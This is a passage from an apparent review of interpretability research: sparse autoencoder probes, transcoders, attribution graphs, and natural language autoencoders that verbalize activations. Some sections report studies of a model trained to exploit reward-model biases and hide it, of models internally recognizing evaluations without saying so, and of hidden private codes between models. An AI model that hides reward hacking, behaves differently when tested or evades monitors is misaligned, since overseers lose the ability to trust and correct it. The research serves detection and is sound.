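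An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and new prompts. Single latents could not fit even the training data, and a probe on about 20 latents worked well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The researchers had expected a probe on only a few latents to handle new prompts best, because it would have fewer accidental patterns to rely on. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

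In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving less priority to fundamental SAE research. It cited this result and other groups' failures to improve on simpler methods for removing knowledge from models or steering them with SAEs. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* found no consistent advantage for SAE probes over other methods under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. The researchers write that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

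Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise, since nobody had shown that relying on fewer concepts should improve generalisation. Another commenter added that a model's own concept might differ slightly from what people mean by "harmful intent". A probe trained on human labels would then fit those labels better, while the SAE latent might better predict what the model does, such as whether it refuses. Nanda replied that the decision rested on many results, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

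Marks is right about the probes on a few latents, which depend on a further assumption about generalisation. The information missing from the reconstruction is harder to dismiss, and Marks accepts that poor reconstruction counts against SAEs.

Marks suggested a fairer test, in which a person decides which latents a classifier may use. In an earlier project, Marks and others worked with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied partly on gender. They removed the latents that seemed to be about gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task had been easier than it looked. By the end of the exchange, Marks was content to describe SAEs as "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. On that view, a group of similar activations can be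 worth looking at even if the network doesn't treat it as a unit.

### Newer variants

Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs had made substantial progress on absorption. The nesting helps because a general latent in the smallest dictionary can't rely on more specific latents to cover its exceptions. However, this design was one of the three that recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

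Another problem is that even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, many of them concerned with syntax or particular words. To address this, Der and colleagues averaged the activations over each turn (one message from the user or the model) and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and answered 95 instead of 88. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the new SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

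In a larger comparison judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge preferred the new latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to pick out the right turn from ten, it was correct 74% of the time with the new latents and 95% with ordinary latents, which often identify specific words. These results show that the new latents are convenient for reading transcripts, but they do not test whether the model uses them. No later layer receives the average of a whole turn as its input, so a latent that describes the average well need not correspond to any step in the model's computation.

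## Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computes the next activation from it. Researchers train transcoders to imitate that computation. The transcoder in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the vector x that enters the layer. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² plus the same L1 penalty as in an SAE, where T(x) is the transcoder's prediction.

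The new target makes it easier to trace circuits. Suppose a researcher has SAEs before and after an MLP layer and finds that, in one sentence, a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. The effect passes through many neurons, whose responses depend on everything else in the activation, so it may not occur in the next sentence. With transcoders, latent i contributes

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to latent j in a later layer at the same position, where zᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is the direction it writes and eⱼ is the pattern that latent j responds to. Only zᵢ depends on the text. A researcher can calculate the dot product without running the network at all. Dunefsky and colleagues did the same with token embeddings. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could guess that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones,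 before seeing any text that activates it.

Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as those of SAEs. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, they found a pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared a transcoder and an SAE on a network whose true output directions were known. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the SAE's.

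Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a term Sx to the output. The matrix S handles the linear part of the layer's behaviour, and they left its interpretation to later work. In one comparison on Pythia-160M, putting an ordinary transcoder into the model raised its loss by 1.23%, an SAE by 1.10% and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. Labels for the skip transcoder's latents also best predicted which texts would activate them, but label scores of this kind often fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

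Transcoders also carry a risk that SAEs do not. As Olah explains, an SAE only has to describe an activation, and a description in unusual terms can still be true. A transcoder performs a computation, and it can get the right result in a different way from the layer it replaces.

### Cross-layer transcoders

In an ordinary transcoder, each latent writes only to the output of its own layer. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method based on cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the third layer, for example, is

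ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃,

where z₁ lists the activations of the first layer's latents and D₁₃ contains the directions they write to the third layer. Anthropic's researchers trained one with 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations because networks often strengthen the same information in successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path in which every step was a latent for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with latents in the first layer.

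### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains why a model produced one particular token after one particular prompt. The researchers build it as follows:

1. **Replace the layers.** They substitute the transcoder's predictions for the outputs of all the MLP layers. The result is the replacement model.
2. **Freeze attention.** They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the scales used in normalisation, and hold these fixed. Each latent's direct effect on later latents is then linear.
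3. **Add error terms.** At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the prediction. If a coordinate should be 5 and the transcoder gives 4.2, the error term is 0.8.
4. **Trace linear effects.** The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An edge from a latent has a strength equal to the latent's activation times a weight. The edges into a latent add up to its input before its threshold applies.
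5. **Prune.** They calculate how much each node influences the output through all paths, direct and indirect, and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of that influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500.
6. **Group by hand.** They label the remaining latents and combine those with similar roles into "supernodes".

After the third step, the replacement model's outputs on that prompt exactly match the original's. This isn't evidence that the transcoder is right, because the error terms guarantee a match for any transcoder, however bad.

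In the last step, the researcher has much of the same freedom as someone writing an explanation by hand. In one prompt, the model had to complete an acronym, and three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual grouping.

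### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to latents that promote "Austin". Some edges also run directly from the Dallas latents to the Austin latents.

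This graph describes the replacement model. To test whether Haiku works the same way, Lindsey and colleagues altered Haiku's own activations. Inhibiting the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. The researchers then built a second graph for a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas latents in the original prompt and activated the California latents from the second graph, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

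Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use this case to distinguish an explanation from its test. The graph describes Haiku accurately only if the replacement model is faithful, but Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento". If the replacement had misdescribed Haiku's computation, the predicted effects would probably not have appeared. The test is still not fully independent of the replacement, because the experimenters changed the transcoder's latents.

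The researchers' method of intervening also makes some of the confirmations automatic. They hold the MLP outputs at altered values over a range of layers, and within that range, direct effects have to agree with the graph. Suppose A activates B in a graph, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. Inhibiting A then weakens B almost by construction, so only the effects on C and on the answer test the explanation. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and they often had to push latents to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero did too little. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku's answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, but it provides little evidence of how much the two-step route contributes compared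 with the direct one.

### How well the replacement matches

Without frozen attention and error terms, the replacement model is much less accurate. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of test cases. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model, with 88 active latents per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 235.

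*Circuit Tracing* measures the importance of the error terms with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that does not come from error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. If each node in a chain of three gets 20% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. A representative graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With ordinary transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

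High completeness can be misleading. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a language model but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06, because the error terms absorbed what the transcoder no longer captured.

The researchers also tested whether graphs predict the effects of interventions. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When they made the same small change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew much larger over further layers, so the long paths, which make a graph interesting, are the least certain.

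Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published cases are successes, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A practiced reader usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, not counting time spent on interventions.

Some of the failures follow from how the researchers build the graphs. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it can't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, since the researchers fix the attention weights in advance. In another case, a user requested malware in scrambled capital letters and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody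 could trace the cause of the refusal.

### The absolute-value model

In Olah's absolute-value model, the transcoder recovered the layer's own mechanism, ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ) for each coordinate, but it also memorised a point that appeared repeatedly in the training data, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The latent responsible has the form

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b),

which recognises p and outputs it. For a concrete version, take λ = 1 and b = 2. On p itself the dot product is 3, so the latent has strength 1 and outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is correct. The ordinary latents for those three coordinates shifted so that they were no longer active on p.

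The difference shows up near p. If the first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, the real layer lowers only the first output. The latent's strength falls to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs to 0.9 unless other latents compensate. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on how often the point occurred multiplied by how strongly training enforced sparsity.

The proposed remedy is to compare these responses during training. The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the real layer's Jacobian has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, because each output depends on one input. The memorising latent adds entries that connect all three coordinates. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians,

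‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

and estimated it cheaply with random vectors. The memorising latent disappeared, although the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

Olah points out two difficulties with matching a transcoder's Jacobian to the real layer's. A transcoder can improve the match artificially by learning latents that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. And if the real layer stores features in superposition, its Jacobian also contains small effects from neurons shared between features, which a good transcoder should not copy. It is therefore unclear how closely the two Jacobians should match.

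A transcoder has to reproduce the network's state after every layer, which also limits how far its computation can differ from the network's. Similarly, two sorting programs that agreed on the contents of memory after each operation would probably be the same program. This argument is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write the results of later layers in advance.

### Jacobians in real models

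*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of ordinary transcoders with those of the layers they replace. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. Latents that nearly copied a single neuron of the original layer also reached about 0.3 alone, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. Superposition might keep even a good transcoder's score well below 1, but it would not explain why nearly all of the agreement comes from copied neurons.

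The copied neurons were also more likely to reappear when training started from different random weights. In a TopK transcoder with about a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared, and about half of those were copies. Across 13 public transcoders, copies often made up around half of the active latents in late layers.

If transcoders rely mostly on latents that copy neurons, researchers might do as well with the neurons themselves. *Circuit Tracing* had found that neurons performed clearly worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but then kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction to their output. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. So some of what transcoders reconstruct seems not to affect the model's behaviour. Transcoders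 were better at representing specific two-word phrases. In 75.6% of cases, they had a latent that responded most strongly to the right phrase, while almost no cases had such a neuron. It is uncertain whether the model itself treats each phrase as a unit.

### Skipped steps

A 2026 paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates a problem specific to the cross-layer design. Its researchers built a network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", with inputs of 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer computes

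e = ReLU(a − b − 1), and f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

so one of these is 1 if a and b differ. It computes g and h from c and d in the same way. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

An ordinary transcoder for each layer recovered the two steps. A cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected a case in which one of the pairs did not differ. The transcoder had therefore replaced a two-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits, even though the second layer of the real network depends on the first layer's results, and cutting the connection between them destroys the answer.

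The sparsity penalty favors this because it depends on the combined length of all the directions a latent writes. Ignoring the penalty's other details, a latent that is active with strength 1 and writes a direction of length 1 to one layer adds 1 to the penalty. If it also writes a direction of length 1 to the next layer, the combined length rises to √2, which adds only about 0.41 more. A separate latent in the next layer would add another 1. If training instead limits the number of active latents, the extra direction doesn't count toward the limit. SAEs absorb general features into specific ones for much the same reason.

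The evidence from real models is preliminary. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer had more than three times the number of active latents in many later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while in graphs from ordinary transcoders, the contributions grew steadily with depth. The two Gemma transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training may explain some of that contrast.

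The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the graph from ordinary transcoders, latents for forms of "sell" combine with latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents were active in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 controls. Inhibiting the verb latents changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The graph from cross-layer transcoders had no counterpart to these latents and suggested that the model looks up memorised text. The researchers say they can't be sure which graph is right without a known circuit, since the intermediate step could be an artefact of the ordinary transcoders.

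*Circuit Tracing* had already described a possible case of this kind. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders revealed that latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph could not show this reinforcement. The direct edges from Dallas to Austin deserve similar caution. Lindsey and colleagues interpret them as a shortcut inside Haiku, but a cross-layer transcoder could produce them even if Haiku always used Texas as an intermediate step. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because the intervention on Haiku supports it.

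One reader of the researchers' early write-up cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about new cases, and asked to see inputs, such as values other than 1 and −1, on which the cross-layer transcoder gave wrong answers. The researchers liked the test but replied that two methods can agree on every input and still differ, as when one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. They are right about what faithfulness means, but the test would still be valuable. The transcoder had seen all 16 possible inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how its mistake would affect predictions about new cases.

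Another reader argued that a one-step account might be faithful too, since a single layer could compute the same function. The reader also said the licence example showed only that the transcoder had missed a latent in the middle of the network. The researchers answered that a one-step account can't be faithful to a network that takes two steps, however accurate its outputs. They said their point was that the training objective encourages transcoders to miss intermediate latents.

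The researchers' preferred remedy, which they had not tried, was to penalise the directions written to each layer separately, so that a second direction would be penalised as much as a second latent. A reader who tried this penalty on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. The researchers also suggested letting each latent write only to the next few layers, which would take less compute to train but still let a latent skip steps within that range.

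## Models trained to describe activations in words

Someone has to label the latents of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder before anyone can read its explanations. A verbalizer avoids this step by describing the activation in words. It is also very expressive, because it is a language model with its own knowledge of the world and has been extensively trained to produce plausible text.

### Asking questions about an activation

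The simplest verbalizers need no extra training. In Patchscopes, a researcher copies an activation from the target model, the one under study, into a second copy of the same model while that copy processes an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". The researcher then reads how the second copy continues the sentence.

Other methods fine-tune the verbalizer on questions with known answers. For example, researchers might tell the target to discuss quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the verbalizer to answer questions about what the target will discuss. One such method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), gives the verbalizer the activations of every token at one layer.

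A verbalizer can answer many questions correctly even if all it learns from the activations is the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with six kinds of factual question used in earlier evaluations, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete. When they gave Llama 3 only the input text and the question, it was right 64% of the time, the same as a LIT verbalizer that read Llama 3's activations. Patchscopes scored 38%. For Ministral, the text alone scored 68% and LIT scored 61%.

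They also trained a model to recover the input text from one layer's activations, then gave the recovered text to Llama 3 with the question. On four of the six kinds of question, this method did at least as well as LIT on the same layer. A high score on these questions therefore shows that the activations preserve the input, which the researcher already has, but doesn't show what the target model did with it.

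In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of invented people, so that only the target had been trained on those facts. In the first version, a person's name was a clue to their country and tastes, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so the verbalizers were apparently inferring the answers from the names. In a third version, with made-up names and made-up attributes, neither LIT nor Patchscopes gave any correct answers.

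The scores may also have been low because the target knew the facts but did not represent them in the layers the verbalizers read. The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence that a verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues taught made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A verbalizer that only translated the target's activations should have scored zero, but LIT gave the answers it had learned to between 12% and 45% of the questions, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but the target had never encountered the values either.

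Verbalizers can sometimes recover information that is absent from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites work on activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained to answer many kinds of questions. In that work, the oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations.

### Natural language autoencoders

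Verbalizers that learn from questions need training examples for which somebody knows the answer. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that doesn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to pass an activation through a written description. As with a sparse autoencoder, the aim is to rebuild the activation, but the code in the middle is English text instead of a list of latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works as follows:

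1. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. It receives a prompt that asks for a description, with the activation h in place of one token's embedding, and writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the explanation, but not h, and outputs an estimate ĥ.
3. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

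The reported score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

Plain copies of the target model could not do this. The verbalizer had never received such an activation as a token, so it wrote nonsense. To give both models a warm start, the researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this step, the fraction of variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4.

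Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. This training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations from which the reconstructor recovers the activation more accurately. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations. Good reconstruction doesn't require readable text, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to those it made after the warm start. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even while reconstruction improved.

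The two models could also use readable text to carry a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, reordering their passages and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the warm start means the way NLAs describe a model's thoughts comes partly from Claude's guesses about those thoughts.

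NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to use them to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What the explanations have helped to find

The most convincing success involved early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned others. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples in the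 training data. Because the faulty data could be inspected directly, this conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested explanations by editing them. They asked Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the activation at the end of that line referred repeatedly to a rabbit, as if the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

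A vector made from a text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanations to describe even numbers as penalised, and the resulting vector made odd answers much more common than a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld accept that this causally links the activation to the choice, but not that it reveals a belief, since the vector may act like an added instruction. The behaviour was also fragile, and the experiment doesn't seem to work on Anthropic's public service.

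In another test, an AI agent had to find what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers had trained this version on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias favoured recipes with chocolate. The researchers had then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could discover the underlying cause without access to the training data, typically by asking the model for a recipe and finding explanations that mentioned known reward model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

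There are reasons to be careful with this result. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights may have contained information about the invented study, the problem Li and colleagues identified. The activation seems to have mattered too, because NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

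Anthropic also uses NLAs to check whether a model represents a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They counted more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, no response mentioned testing openly. They counted 4% of responses in ordinary coding sessions. In all 11 evaluations where they made the prompts more realistic, the count fell or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only recorded how artificial a prompt looked would give the same results. The NLA probably detects something that differs between tests and real use, but these experiments can't show that it is a belief about being tested.

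### Confabulation

NLAs also confabulate, or state invented details as fact. For a text about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. They therefore read explanations for themes and check anything important by other means. For example, when Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator, they used an attribution graph to confirm that the model had worked out the answer beforehand.

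Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the text. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. The explanations were still informative, because another language model that saw only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

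One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation wrongly called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of those surnames resemble Grizzell, which may be why they were useful for rebuilding the activation.

Some of the claims that Lek and colleagues counted as unsupported could still be true of the activation. The first line of the couplet doesn't mention a rabbit, so checking the explanation against the text would count the rabbit as an invention, although it was the interesting part of the explanation. This can't excuse wrong names, but it means the error rate for claims about the text is not the error rate for claims about the model, which nobody has measured.

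More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which researchers started training an NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions. Its reconstructions ended up explaining 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA.

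### What the reconstructor can catch

The reconstructor might still help separate true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. Deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims.

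Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a released NLA for a Qwen model by replacing specific claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. This noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of an explanation and hardly at all on individual details.

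Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor could reliably infer something about the activation from a false word. A reconstructor trained separately depended much less on these words but still used the true claims. Paraphrasing had revealed little sign of such codes in Anthropic's NLAs, so these codes may be less common in large models.

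### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these failures follow from the reconstruction objective. They imagine an explanation claiming that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second claim would not make the reconstruction worse, and neither would replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, training rewards it for moving the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

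They interpret the deletion test the same way. On this reading, false claims related to the text help reconstruction because they point to roughly the right region of activation space, and true claims help more because they usually point closer. The edited explanations are consistent with this. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" moved the reconstruction, but only an experiment on the model showed what the change did.

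The argument proves that a false explanation can score well, but true explanations may still have an advantage in practice. Denamganaï measured this advantage for one released NLA. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's own explanation with eight explanations of activations from other conversations. The NLA's reconstructor turned each explanation back into an activation. The right explanation produced an activation closer to the real one in all 320 comparisons.

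Denamganaï then had another language model rewrite the explanations so that they stayed fluent but included one, two or four false claims. One rewrite only changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original explanation beat the altered one in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With a single false claim, it won 60%, and the margin of error included 50%.

The size of the changes helps to explain the difference. The activation reconstructed from a correct explanation was about 22 degrees away from the real one. Using another conversation's explanation added about 24 degrees to this error. Introducing one false claim added 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim in nearly the same words.

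The test favored the NLA in one way, because the judge could compare each explanation with the real activation, which a human reader can't interpret. But the 60% may understate what the reconstructor can detect. Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true, while Lek and colleagues found 93% of claims unsupported in a released NLA for the same Qwen model. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" left no true claim for the judge to prefer. The test also covers only claims about the conversation. Claims about what a model intends matter more for safety, and no one has shown that the reconstruction score indicates whether those are true.

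### Proposed repairs

Šekrst and Geld would keep the NLA as it is and change how people report its output. They would put statements that identify an activation in one field and statements about its role in another, and treat the second kind as hypotheses until an experiment on the model supported them. To test one, a researcher could edit the statement, see whether the reconstruction changes, and use the difference to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment. This is sensible, but it can be hard to apply to hidden motives, because there may be no independent evidence of what the model was doing.

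Denamganaï proposes rewarding the NLA during training for preferring true explanations to closely matched false ones. This would address the failure directly, but it requires knowing which explanations are true, and nobody knows that for claims about a model's intentions.

Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction objective, in a method called Flow-NLA. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, each with length 1. An explanation that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, so the best single guess has the same expected squared error as it would without the explanation. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use the explanation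 "left or right" to determine that the activation points right.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The explanations stayed about as informative. This is an improvement, but most claims still lacked support in the text, and the new objective, like the old one, doesn't directly reward truth.

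Dingeto instead changes the target model, training it so that simple linear classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. With this training, about 44% of the context words that a new verbalizer stated for the small model Pythia-160M were true, up from 6%. A separate probe could also tell the true words from the false ones much more reliably. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it shows that an activation contains a fact, not that the model uses it.

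### Models that explain their own computations

Another approach trains a verbalizer on the results of experiments, so that each training answer has a source outside the verbalizer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models on three tasks:

- **Describe a feature.** Given a direction from a sparse autoencoder, name the kind of text that activates it.
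- **Predict a patch.** For a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", predict whether copying in an activation from a prompt about Rome would change the output, and to what.
- **Predict the effect of a hint.** For a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, predict whether the model's answer would change without it.

The model under study stayed fixed, and the explainer was either a fine-tuned copy of it or a different model. Copies generally did better. For features of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy was more accurate than explainers based on other models, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It also needed less than 1% of the training data to match a method that looks up the most similar known feature and reuses its label. On the hint task, Qwen was the better explainer overall, but each model had an advantage in explaining itself.

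Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. However, a copy of the target model may explain the target's activations better simply because it already works with activations in the same format, while a model of a different size has to learn to translate them. In their experiments, explainers were more accurate the more similar they were to the target.

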